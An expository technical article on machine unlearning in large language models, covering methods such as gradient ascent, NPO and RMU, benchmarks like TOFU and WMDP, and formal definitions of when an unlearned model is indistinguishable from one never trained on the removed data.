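# Making an Unlearned Language Model Indistinguishable from One That Never Learned the Content

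## Unlearning and the model it tries to imitate

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer shows the influence of some of its training data. Researchers first studied it in classifiers, such as systems that label images, and since about 2023 they have applied it to large language models. In its most demanding version, the goal is a model that behaves like one that was never trained on that data.

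A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text it computes a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. Training runs the model over existing text and adjusts its parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights) so that the token that really came next gets more probability. The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For a question $q$ with an answer $a$ of $|a|$ tokens, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, define it as

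$$\ell(q,a) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\log p(a_i \mid q, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_{<i}$ is the part of the answer that comes before token $i$. The loss is zero if the model was certain of every token and grows without limit as the probability of the right tokens approaches zero. Gradient descent lowers it in many small steps. Developers do this first on an enormous corpus, mostly from the web (pretraining), and then often on a smaller chosen dataset (fine-tuning).

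This procedure doesn't store each fact in a particular place. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) describe knowledge as spread over entangled parameters, so trying to remove one fact tends to damage unrelated abilities. Nobody has an operation for language models equivalent to deleting a row from a database.

### Two reasons to remove something

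One reason to make a model unlearn content is that someone asks for it to be deleted. Language models can repeat parts of their training text, including personal details and passages from novels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, interpret the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's privacy act as requiring developers to delete a person's information from a trained model on request. Authors have also sued over copyrighted text. Maini and colleagues give the example of a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and does not want a chatbot to answer questions about her. In cases like hers, someone can in principle identify the documents to remove.

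The other reason for unlearning is to remove dangerous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, worry about models that help a user build a biological weapon or attack a computer network. Developers mostly guard against this by training models to refuse such requests, but attackers have found ways around the refusals (jailbreaks). A model without the knowledge could provide little help even if jailbroken. The target is a whole area of expertise rather than a list of documents, and Li and colleagues wanted a method that could remove all of it using only a limited sample.

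### Original, unlearned and reference models

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, includes the question "What genre of books does Carmen Montenegro predominantly write in?" Montenegro is an invented author, and the dataset's answer is historical fiction. Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a model on question-and-answer pairs about her and many other invented authors, and now has to remove what the model learned about her.

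The *original model* is the trained model as it stands before unlearning, and it answers correctly. The pairs about Montenegro are the *forget set*, and the pairs about the other authors are the *retain set*. An unlearning method takes the original model and changes it into the *unlearned model*. The *reference model* is one that went through the same training with the forget set left out, so it has never met the name. Other authors call it the retain, retrained or oracle model. (Zhang and colleagues use "reference model" for the original model, which is a trap for anyone reading their formulas.)

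In exact unlearning, the developer trains the reference model and discards the original. This meets the standard by construction, because the forget set had no part in the training. For a large model, though, repeating the training run for every batch of requests is very expensive. Requests also arrive at different times. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for deletion 31 days apart under the GDPR, which allows 30 days for each request. The developer has to finish removing the first person's data and then start again on the updated model. In 2026, Shankar and colleagues still call retraining infeasible, and they conclude that none of the method families they reviewed produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

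Most research therefore concerns approximate unlearning, which starts from the original model and changes it with a short burst of further training. Success depends partly on what the unlearned model does when someone asks about Montenegro. Four answers are worth keeping in mind:

- The true answer: "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction."
- Gibberish: "Carmen genre the genre writes writes writes"
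- A refusal: "I do not know the answer."
- A plausible guess: "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance."

The true answer and the guess come from TOFU, where GPT-4 wrote the guess as a deliberately false version of the true answer. The refusal is one of about a hundred stock phrases that Maini and colleagues used in a baseline method. The gibberish is made up, but it is close to what they got from a model after two passes of unlearning. That model began a sentence about another author sensibly and then repeated the word "running".

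### The usual objective

Most methods minimise a sum of two losses. In the notation of Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, the developer looks for weights $\theta$ that

$$\text{minimise}\quad \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \gamma\,\ell_r(\theta; D_r),$$

where $D_f$ is the forget set and $D_r$ the retain set. The forget loss $\ell_f$ falls as the model loses the unwanted knowledge. The retain loss $\ell_r$ rises if the model gets worse at everything else, and the number $\gamma \ge 0$ sets how much that matters. A common retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set. Another is the KL divergence between the original and the changed model's next-token probabilities on the retain set. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical.

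The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

**Gradient ascent** runs training backwards. Ordinary training lowers the loss on an example, so gradient ascent raises it on the forget set, which amounts to minimising

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. For Montenegro, each step makes the sentence about historical fiction less likely. The hope is that this roughly undoes what training on those pairs did.

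Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because log-probability can fall forever and the loss therefore has no minimum. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, the gradient on an example hardly shrinks even after the classifier has stopped predicting the unwanted label, so the weights keep drifting away at a constant speed. They call the result catastrophic collapse. Yao, Xu and Liu (2023), in *Large Language Model Unlearning*, used gradient ascent to stop a small model, OPT-1.3B, from giving harmful replies. After about 200 batches, the loss on the harmful examples had passed 60, which looks like thorough forgetting, yet the model still gave harmful replies. After about 1,000 batches, it answered harmful prompts with blank space or nonsense, and it gave nonsense to ordinary questions too.

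**Negative preference optimization** (NPO) is the fix that Zhang and colleagues proposed. It comes from direct preference optimization, a way of fine-tuning a model on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. NPO drops the preferred answer and keeps only the bad one, which here is the text to forget:

$$\ell_f = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{orig}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

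Here $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model and $\beta > 0$ is a setting. The gradient is the gradient of the ascent loss times a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta}+\pi_{\text{orig}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models are the same, so $W = 1$ and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. As the answer becomes less likely, $W$ shrinks and the updates weaken. If every token in a ten-token answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, $W$ is about 0.18 with $\beta = 0.1$, the value Lee and colleagues used, and practically zero with $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent.

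Zhang and colleagues proved that the weights' distance from their starting point grows only logarithmically with the number of steps under NPO, but linearly under gradient ascent. The proof covers logistic regression, which is much simpler than a language model, but their experiments on TOFU are consistent with it. Models trained with gradient ascent tended to end up repeating words, while those trained with NPO and a retain loss wrote fluent sentences in the usual format with the wrong facts. They conjecture that the retain loss preserves the sentence templates while the NPO term removes the particular facts.

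**Representation misdirection for unlearning** (RMU) works inside the model instead of on its output probabilities. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes on a list of numbers called activations. RMU picks a middle layer and trains the model so that on forget-set text its activations $M_\theta(x)$ land on a fixed, meaningless target:

$$\ell_f = \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{v}\rVert_2^2\big],$$

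where $\mathbf{v}$ is a random vector drawn once before training and $c$ sets its size. The retain loss is the squared distance between the model's activations and the original model's on harmless text. As the LessWrong post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* puts the idea, hazardous input should scramble the activations and other input should leave them alone.

In the first version of their paper, Li and colleagues called the method CUT and steered the model's activations towards those of a novice. They computed the direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at" a topic from those for "You are a novice at" it. This target at least tries to represent someone who lacks the knowledge, but it is the model's own representation of a novice, which need not resemble a model that never read the material. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* presents the method as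 RMU, which steers towards a random vector, and later work uses this random target. Chen and colleagues show that after RMU, a 34-billion-parameter model answered a question about plague with broken fragments and the word "Answer" over and over, but handled a question about clustering algorithms normally. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning*, a December 2025 paper that builds on RMU, criticises RMU's perturbations as unstructured.

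None of these three forget losses compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO make the forget-set answers less likely without specifying what should replace them, and RMU pushes the model's activations on forget-set text toward a random vector. Any resemblance between the two models is a by-product that researchers check for afterwards.

### Three benchmarks

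TOFU consists of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, and the task is to forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. GPT-4 wrote the profiles from preset attributes such as birthplace and genre, so a model can only have learned them from the fine-tuning. Training a reference model therefore takes one more small fine-tuning run. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

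MUSE, from Lee and colleagues, uses real text from BBC news articles collected after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter books. The base models had not seen this text in pretraining, so here too training a reference model is practical. MUSE's six criteria cover verbatim copying, leftover factual knowledge, signs that the data was ever in the training set, general ability, and how well the method handles large forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

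The published version of WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions use precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge as proxies, because publishing that knowledge itself would help attackers. Researchers apply unlearning directly to a standard chat model that learned the material in pretraining, so WMDP has no reference model for comparison.

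### What a model that never read about her would answer

Of the four responses to the Montenegro question, gibberish is the easiest to rule out. The reference model learned to write from everything outside the forget set, which is nearly all of the training data, so it still writes grammatically when a question contains an unfamiliar name.

A reference model trained on the other authors will still give the true answer, "Historical Fiction", some probability, as it will romance, because it has learned what sort of genres those authors write in. Maini and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 out of 1 for word overlap with the right answers before it was trained on any of the authors and 0.98 afterwards, though much of the initial overlap probably comes from words that any sensible answer shares with the question. A method that drives the probability of "Historical Fiction" to almost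 nothing therefore leaves the unlearned model less likely to give the right answer than a model that never learned it.

Of the two remaining possibilities, refusing and guessing, guessing seems much more likely in TOFU. Its fine-tuning data consists of questions about authors followed by confident, complete answers, so a model fine-tuned only on that pattern will most likely answer with a genre. Refusal training also tends to spread to questions outside the forget set. Zhang and colleagues report that models taught to say "I don't know" about the forget set began to say it in reply to commonsense questions, which the reference model would not do.

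Yao and colleagues state that matching a retrained model is not their goal, and they argue that giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. They object to a rival method for forgetting Harry Potter partly because the resulting model might describe him as an actor, writer or director. The objection has some merit when a real person has asked for deletion, since a fluent guess could be a false statement about her. But it is an objection to imitating the reference model, and does not change how that model would answer, which depends on the rest of its training. After TOFU's fine-tuning it would probably guess, but if it were an assistant that had learned to admit when it does not recognise a name, it might well refuse.

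## What indistinguishable means, and to whom

Whether an unlearned model is indistinguishable from a reference model depends on the observer and what they can see. Researchers define this precisely with a guessing game like those used in cryptography. Someone flips a fair coin that the observer can't see. On heads, they train a model on all the TOFU authors and then make it unlearn Carmen Montenegro. On tails, they train a reference model without any data about her. The observer receives the resulting model and guesses which kind it is.

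Blind guessing wins half the time. The unlearned model is *indistinguishable* from the reference model, for that observer, if the observer can do no better. Let $h$ be the hit rate, the probability that the observer says "unlearned" when the model is unlearned, and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability of saying "unlearned" about a reference model. The observer's success rate, also called balanced accuracy, is

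$$\frac{h + (1-f)}{2},$$

and the gap $h - f$ is the observer's advantage. Suppose an observer asks about Montenegro and says "unlearned" whenever the reply is gibberish. If 60% of unlearned models and 1% of reference models reply with gibberish, the observer is right 79.5% of the time. The developer could push that down to 50% by switching to a method that produces fluent guesses, but an observer who looked at probabilities instead of text might still win. So a claim of indistinguishability has to state what the observer can see, and it has to hold for every test that such an observer could run.

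*Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) uses a variant of the game in which the observer knows that the model is unlearned and must say whether the data points it receives all come from the forget set or all come from a test set the model never saw. This is a form of membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model trained on a given example. Researchers often report the raw success of such an attack as a measure of unlearning, but Tu and colleagues object that even a retrained model can score badly on it. If the forget set contains easy examples, for instance, an attack that treats low loss as a sign of membership will classify them as training data even when the model never trained on them. Tu and colleagues therefore average over all the ways of splitting the data, so that each example is in the forget set as often as in the test set.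 This cancels the attack's bias, and the observer has an advantage of exactly zero against a retrained model.

### Three different comparisons

The coin game compares an unlearned model with a reference model. Many results that look similar instead compare an unlearned model with the original, as Chen, Pal and colleagues do when they train classifiers to detect unlearning. Telling those two models apart doesn't show that unlearning failed, because a model that never learned the content also differs from the original.

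*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a toy example. A linear model multiplies each component of its input by a weight and sums the results. In the training set, the input of example $i$ has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, and the right output is $i$. If training starts with all weights at zero, the third weight moves to about 3 when example 3 is in the data and stays at zero when it isn't. A single query with example 3's input therefore distinguishes the original model, which outputs about 3, from the reference model, which outputs 0. Unlearning has failed if the unlearned model still gives the same output as the original.

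Guo and colleagues also use the example to show that two models can be distinguishable even when their weights are close. Suppose an unlearning algorithm shrinks the third weight to 0.001. The unlearned model is then very close to the reference model, but anyone who reads that weight knows that example 3 was in the training data.

In the coin game, the observer receives a single model but knows how both kinds are made and could train examples of each for comparison. Someone who downloads a chatbot usually can't do this and has to rely on general expectations about models that nobody has unlearned. Gibberish on one narrow topic from an otherwise fluent model is strong evidence of unlearning, since ordinary training rarely produces it. A refusal is much weaker evidence, because developers train models to refuse many kinds of requests. An unlearned model could therefore be easy to identify in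 the coin game and still go unnoticed in practice.

### What the observer can see

Access comes in roughly four levels:

- With answers only, the observer types questions and reads replies, as any user of a hosted chatbot can.
- With token probabilities, the observer also sees how likely the model considered each possible next token.
- With activations, the observer sees the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it processes a prompt.
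- With the weights, the observer can run the model privately, inspect any parameter and train the model further.

Each level includes the ones above it in the list, because someone with the weights can compute everything else. A model that is indistinguishable to every observer with the weights is therefore indistinguishable to every observer who only reads answers, but the reverse is not true. With RMU, for example, someone reading activations would still notice the single random target for all hazardous prompts even if the developer hid the garbled text behind a stock refusal.

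Asking the same question many times narrows the gap between the first two levels. Suppose a reference model gives "historical fiction" as Montenegro's genre 5% of the time, and the unlearned model practically never does. An observer who sees token probabilities can spot the difference immediately. An observer who sees only answers would have to collect 59 replies, because a reference model has a 95% chance of naming the genre at least once in that many.

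An observer may also hold both the old version of the model and the new one. This can accompany any of the four levels.

### Exact and approximate definitions

Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, gave a definition of exact deletion that allows for randomness in training. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the dataset, and $D_{-i}$ the dataset without example $i$. A deletion operation $R$ takes the trained model and the example to delete, and produces a new model. It is exact if

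$$R(D, A(D), i) \overset{d}{=} A(D_{-i}),$$

where the symbol means that the two sides are equal in distribution: every possible model is as likely to come out of deletion as out of retraining. *Learning to Unlearn* (2026) still defines exact unlearning in this way.

Retraining satisfies the definition trivially, but simple models can satisfy it with less computation. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya et al., 2021) gives the example of a model that is just an average. The average of 2, 4 and 9 is 5. Deleting the 9 means multiplying 5 by three, subtracting 9 and dividing by two, which gives 3, exactly what averaging 2 and 4 from scratch would give.

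Language models have no such shortcut, so the useful definitions allow some slack. Guo and colleagues adapted theirs from differential privacy, a standard that limits how much any one person's data can affect the output of a computation. Their removal mechanism $M$ satisfies $(\epsilon,\delta)$-certified removal if, for every dataset $D$, every example $x$ in it and every set $T$ of possible models,

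$$P\big(M(A(D),D,x)\in T\big) \le e^{\epsilon}\,P\big(A(D\setminus x)\in T\big)+\delta,$$

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped. Retraining gives $\epsilon = \delta = 0$.

This inequality limits how well any detector can do in the coin game. Let $T$ be the set of models the detector flags as unlearned. The probability on the left is then its hit rate $h$, and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate $f$, so $h \le e^{\epsilon} f + \delta$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta$ practically zero, $e^{\epsilon}$ is about 1.105, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate catches at most about 5.5% of unlearned models.

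The ceiling on balanced accuracy needs the swapped inequality too. Applied to the models that the detector does not flag, it gives $1-f \le e^{\epsilon}(1-h)$. The gap between $h$ and $f$ is widest when both inequalities are equalities, which happens at $f = 1/(1+e^{\epsilon})$ and $h = e^{\epsilon}/(1+e^{\epsilon})$. Balanced accuracy then equals $h$, which for $\epsilon = 0.1$ is about 52.5%. The guarantee weakens quickly as $\epsilon$ grows:

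| $\epsilon$ (with $\delta \approx 0$) | Most unlearned models caught at 5% false alarms | Highest possible balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |

These limits hold even for an observer who has the weights, unlimited computing power and a copy of the training data, because $T$ can be any set of models and $D$ any dataset.

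The other number, $\delta$, has to be tiny. A provider who retrains for 95% of requests and does nothing for the rest satisfies the definition with $\epsilon = 0$ and $\delta = 0.05$, even though one person in twenty gets no deletion.

Proofs of such guarantees mostly cover models far simpler than a language model. Guo and colleagues work with linear classifiers whose loss has a single minimum. They take one calculated step from the original weights towards the minimum for the remaining data, which leaves a small error that could still reveal the deleted example. To hide this error, they add a random term to the loss during the original training. Sekhari and colleagues also assume convex losses, which have no separate local minima. Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU come with no bound on $\epsilon$ for a language model.

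Guo and colleagues compare the unlearned model with one that comes straight from training, but Sekhari and colleagues first run that comparison model through the unlearning algorithm too, with an empty list of things to delete. They did this because the older definitions require random noise in training even if nobody ever asks for a deletion, and the noise makes the model worse.

Because of this change, an unlearning algorithm could satisfy the newer definition and still leave the same recognisable mark on every model it processes, whether or not there was anything to delete. An observer could see that the algorithm had run but couldn't tell whether it had removed anything. That seems fine for someone who wants her data deleted, but the model could still be distinguished from one that was never put through unlearning.

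### The noise floor

All of these definitions compare distributions of models because training is random. Developers start from random weights and feed in the data in random order. Even with both fixed, training twice can produce different models. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, trace the remaining differences to the training software, which times several routines on the hardware and picks the fastest. Different routines add numbers in different orders. Because computers round as they add, the order slightly changes the sum, and these differences accumulate over many training steps.

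The reference model is therefore one draw from a distribution of possible reference models. The typical difference between two of them on some measurement is the *noise floor* for that measurement. If one reference model gives "historical fiction" a probability of 4% and another gives it 7%, an unlearned model that gives it 6% has done as well as possible on this question. One that gives it 0.001% almost certainly didn't come from the same distribution. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) defines retrain equivalence as a small average distance between the predictions of the unlearned model and those of one retrained model, so the tolerance has to be large enough to cover all of this variation.

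Estimating the floor takes more than one reference model. If an unlearned model came from the same distribution as $k$ reference models, it would have a $1/(k+1)$ chance of being the most extreme of the group on a given measurement, so keeping that chance to at most 5% requires at least 19 reference models. On TOFU that means 19 modest fine-tuning runs, but for content learned in pretraining, training even one reference model is usually impractical.

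The floor depends on what one measures. It tends to be high for distances between weights, because networks trained from different starting points can behave alike with very different weights. Tu and colleagues consider such distances unreliable for this reason. In Guo and colleagues' linear model, though, every retraining run leaves the third weight at exactly zero, so the floor is also zero and a leftover weight of 0.001 is enough to distinguish the unlearned model from a retrained one.

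### The same weights from different data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that you cannot tell from a model's weights whether it has unlearned something. Each training step uses a small batch of examples, which affect the weights only through the average of their gradients. A different batch can have nearly the same average.

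Suppose a model's owner has logged every intermediate set of weights from training, along with the batch that led to the next one. Someone then asks the owner to delete an example. For each batch that contains it, the owner builds many candidate batches from the remaining data and replaces the real batch in the log with the one whose update lands closest to the next logged weights. The logged weights stay the same, but the deleted example no longer appears in the log. An auditor who repeats the steps finds small errors, which the owner can attribute to rounding. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. They prove that if both datasets come from the same source, the chance of finding a close enough replacement approaches certainty as batches grow.

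If training without the example could also have produced the original weights, an owner who must deliver weights that retraining could produce can deliver the original weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, and that someone has to audit whether the owner ran it.

This is a serious problem for definitions that require only that some retraining run could have produced the weights. It is a much smaller problem for the coin game, which depends on how often each procedure produces them, because forged batches are hand-picked and ordinary training on the remaining data would hardly ever draw that sequence. Thudi and colleagues reply that an owner could choose the sampling probabilities so that the two distributions match. But this replaces the training procedure $A$ with a different one, so the reply works only if the owner may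 choose $A$ after the fact. They accept that certified methods give rigorous guarantees and add that someone must check that the owner used one.

It is also unclear how well forging works in practice. Suliman and colleagues compared the rounding errors an honest auditor would see with the errors in forged logs. The forgeries' errors were often several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set the tolerance at the noise floor would catch them. This result covers only attacks that existed in 2024. Suliman and colleagues conjecture that finding an exact forgery from valid data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but they haven't proved it.

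Even with a forgery-proof log, an outsider could not check the distributional definitions directly. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) says that definitions tied to a retrained model generally cannot be audited, because the retrained model is unknown. *zkUnlearner* (2025) instead uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let an auditor check, without seeing the data, that the owner carried out the unlearning steps.

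### Deletion beyond the model

A company whose model has perfectly unlearned a person's data may still have her file on a backup disk. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan, 2020) defines deletion for the whole organisation that collects the data. It compares a real world, where a person hands over her data and later asks for its deletion, with an ideal world, where she never contacts the company. The company complies if the joint distribution of its memory after the deletion and everything that passed between it and everyone else is the same, or nearly the same, in both worlds.

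The observer in this game can therefore see inside the company as well as what outsiders see. Garg and colleagues give the example of a server that stores users' files one after another. If it erases a file and leaves a gap, anyone who can read the disk learns how large the file was, and perhaps whose it was. So a developer who unlearns content but keeps the original weights, or keeps the forget set for the next round of gradient ascent, fails the test however good the released model is.

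The condition on communication is even stricter. If a chatbot told its users about a real person last year, those conversations would not have happened in the ideal world, and unlearning cannot undo them. Garg and colleagues recognise that their definition effectively forbids companies to share personal data with anyone, and they sketch a weaker version for companies that share data but forward deletion requests. They also go beyond the GDPR by requiring companies to delete whatever they derived from the data. The law may be moving that way. Sekhari and colleagues describe a 2021 order by the US Federal Trade Commission that made a company delete models and algorithms built on the data of users who had closed their accounts.

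All of this assumes an honest company that wants to know whether its procedures are adequate. None of this gives the person herself proof, since a dishonest company could keep a secret copy.

### Holding both versions

Deletion was exact in the averaging example, with $\epsilon = \delta = 0$, so someone who sees only the new average of 3 learns nothing about the deleted number. But someone who also saw the old average of 5, and knew that it came from three numbers, could work out that the total fell from 15 to 6 and that the deleted number was 9.

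Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, turned this into an attack on classifiers. The attacker submits an example to the old and new models and receives two sets of class probabilities. A second classifier uses both sets, or the difference between them, to predict whether the model's owner deleted that example. To train this classifier, the attacker builds imitation models on similar data, deletes examples from them and records how the probabilities change.

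The attack works even though the new model was retrained without the example. On a decision tree that generalised well, ordinary membership inference on the original model had an AUC close to 0.5. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a real member above a non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the attacker had both the original and the retrained model, the AUC rose to 0.89. An outsider could hardly tell that a person's record was in the data until it was deleted. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) reports that, in image classifiers, access to both versions also exposes people whose data the owner kept.

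None of this contradicts the definitions of Ginart, Guo and Sekhari, because those definitions compare the new model with a retrained one and don't cover what an observer might remember of the old one. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that their attack still worked when the owner published only the probability of the top class, but failed with only the predicted label. A chatbot that returns only text is closer to the second case, although repeated sampling recovers some of the probabilities. Their experiments did not include language models.

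An old version of the model also helps an observer win the coin game. Approximate unlearning usually moves the original weights only a little, whereas a reference model pretrained from a random start ends up far from them. An observer with the weights of both the original and the tested model can measure the distance between them and win almost every time, however well the unlearned model imitates the reference model's answers. This shows that the model was unlearned, though not necessarily what it lost. A company that runs its model on its own servers can retire the old version, but a developer who released the original weights for download can't get them back. Anyone who kept a copy also still has the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove.

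## Why the never-trained model is hard to define

The coin game requires a reference model, and whoever trains it must first decide what to leave out of its training data. For a deletion request this is easy in principle, because the forget set is a subset of the training data, such as the pairs about Carmen Montenegro.

A developer trying to remove hazardous knowledge might have a collection of papers on dangerous viruses and want the model to lose an ability it learned from those papers and thousands of others. A model retrained without that collection would still have most of the ability, so it is the wrong model to imitate. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two goals. Untraining removes the influence of the particular examples in the forget set, while unlearning, in the paper's stricter sense, removes the whole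 concept those examples represent.

They illustrate this with a small dataset of shapes, in which the forget set contains one star and two circles. A model retrained without these three still recognises the circles, because the remaining data contains many other circles, but it gets the star wrong. Removing the concept "circle or star" would mean retraining without any circles or stars, and they assume the resulting model would fail on all of them.

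So a reference model may know a good deal of what is in the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues quantify this with a memorisation score from Feldman's work of 2020. For example $i$, with input $x_i$ and correct answer $y_i$, it is

$$\text{mem}(A,D,i) = \Pr_{f\sim A(D)}[f(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{f\sim A(D\setminus x_i)}[f(x_i)=y_i],$$

the probability of a right answer from a model that trained on the example, minus the same probability for a model that didn't. For an article stating that Paris is the capital of France, both probabilities are close to 1 and the score is about zero. For the only article about a private individual, they might be 0.9 and 0.01. Untraining should remove that difference and nothing more.

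### Where a topic ends

For the stricter goal, Triantafillou and colleagues define $S^{\text{full}}$ as every example in the training data that captures the unwanted behaviour. The target is a model trained on $D \setminus S^{\text{full}}$, but the algorithm may receive only a sample $S$ of $S^{\text{full}}$. They acknowledge that $S$ doesn't determine $S^{\text{full}}$. Papers on how viruses evade the immune system could be a sample of bioweapons research, virology or immunology, and each choice gives a different reference model.

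Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give more examples of this problem. It is unclear whether a model that has to forget how to help with bomb-making should lose only the step-by-step instructions or also the relevant chemistry, and whether forgetting Stephen King includes forgetting film adaptations of his books. They conclude that an application's policy defines such goals, so developers should call them suppression, editing or refusal and keep "machine unlearning" for cases with a precisely specified forget set.

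Both groups agree that retraining without the sample is the wrong baseline for hazardous knowledge. They disagree about whether any retrained model is the right one. Triantafillou and colleagues' definition provides one, but only after somebody has sorted every training document into topic and background. Two careful biologists would sort the documents differently, and an unlearned model could be close to one biologist's reference model and far from the other's. A claim to have matched "the" never-trained model of virology therefore means little until the developer explains how the documents were sorted. The dispute is partly about words, but it also affects what developers should aim for in such cases, which is a policy question.

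### Facts that the remaining documents imply

Even when everyone agrees on the forget set, people may still be able to infer its contents from the reference model. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with an invented family. The fact to remove is "Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross". The retained data includes "Wyatt Ross's father is Xavier Ross" and "Camila Flores's husband is Xavier Ross". Wyatt could be Camila's stepson, but anyone who extracts the two retained facts from the model can make a good guess at the third.

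Wu and colleagues say that a method *deeply* unlearns a fact only if nobody can derive it from the facts that remain. Let $\mathcal{K}$ be the facts the original model knows, $U$ the facts the method removed, and $\mathcal{R}$ a set of inference rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U, \mathcal{R})$ contains the remaining facts plus everything that follows from them by repeated use of the rules. The method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ only if $k \notin \Omega(\mathcal{K}\setminus U, \mathcal{R})$.

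This requirement conflicts with imitating a model retrained without the one sentence about Camila's child. That reference model can name both Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. A deeply unlearned model must have lost at least one of these facts, so an observer could tell the two models apart by asking about both. The reference model could instead be trained without one of the premises as well, but then someone has to choose which premise to leave out. For more than half of the targets in their dataset of 100 invented people, Wu and colleagues found between 6 and 17 different minimal sets of facts to remove. Each set leads to a different reference model, and the deletion request gives no reason to prefer one.

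Existing methods don't achieve deep unlearning cleanly. Wu and colleagues tried four, including gradient ascent and NPO, on four models. The methods either left enough facts to deduce the target or destroyed more than 20% of the unrelated facts. According to *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026), TOFU and MUSE don't account for whether the target could be reconstructed from related knowledge. That matters to someone who wants a secret gone, but less to someone checking against a retrained model, which could also reconstruct it.

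Models can sometimes draw such inferences by themselves. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and five hidden cities with names like "City 50337". No training document said that City 50337 was Paris, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from the hidden ones. The models could then often say which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers call this ability unreliable, though GPT-4 was better at it than GPT-3.5. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) likewise describes models as struggling to chain several facts learned from separate training documents, though accuracy on simpler deductions rises with model size. Newer models can probably infer more, so a more capable reference model may know more of the removed content.

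Yoon and colleagues describe a similar problem with skills. Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematical reasoning examples without permission and later has to remove their influence. Checking that the model can't answer those questions shows very little, because the examples may have improved its mathematics in general. The unlearned model should be compared with the reference model. If the reference model solves the same broad classes of problems, the unlearned model can keep that ability, and otherwise it should lose it.

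### Retrain equivalence and local methods

The choice of data isn't the only thing that shapes a model. Language models train in stages, such as pretraining, instruction tuning and safety training, and Yu and colleagues show that the order of the stages affects what unlearning does. They measure success by the distance

$$d(\theta_u,\theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u,x_i)-\text{Pred}(\theta_r,x_i)\rVert_2^2,$$

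where $\theta_u$ is the unlearned model, $\theta_r$ a model retrained on the retain set alone, and $x_1,\dots,x_m$ are test inputs. Retrain equivalence holds if $d(\theta_u,\theta_r)\le\varepsilon$ for some chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. This is easier to satisfy than an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee, because it covers only predictions and a single retrained model.

An unlearning method is called *local* if it needs only gradients computed on the forget set. Gradient ascent and NPO are local when used without a retain loss. Local methods are attractive because their runtime depends on the size of the forget set, not on the trillions of tokens in the rest of the training data.

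Local methods can give the exact answer in simple cases, such as deleting the 9 from the average of 2, 4 and 9. That average is 5, the value that minimises the sum of squared distances to the three numbers. At 5, the gradient of the squared distance to 9 is $2(5-9)=-8$, so one step of gradient ascent with step size ¼ gives 3, the average of 2 and 4. The right step size depends on how many numbers there were, but not on the order in which they arrived.

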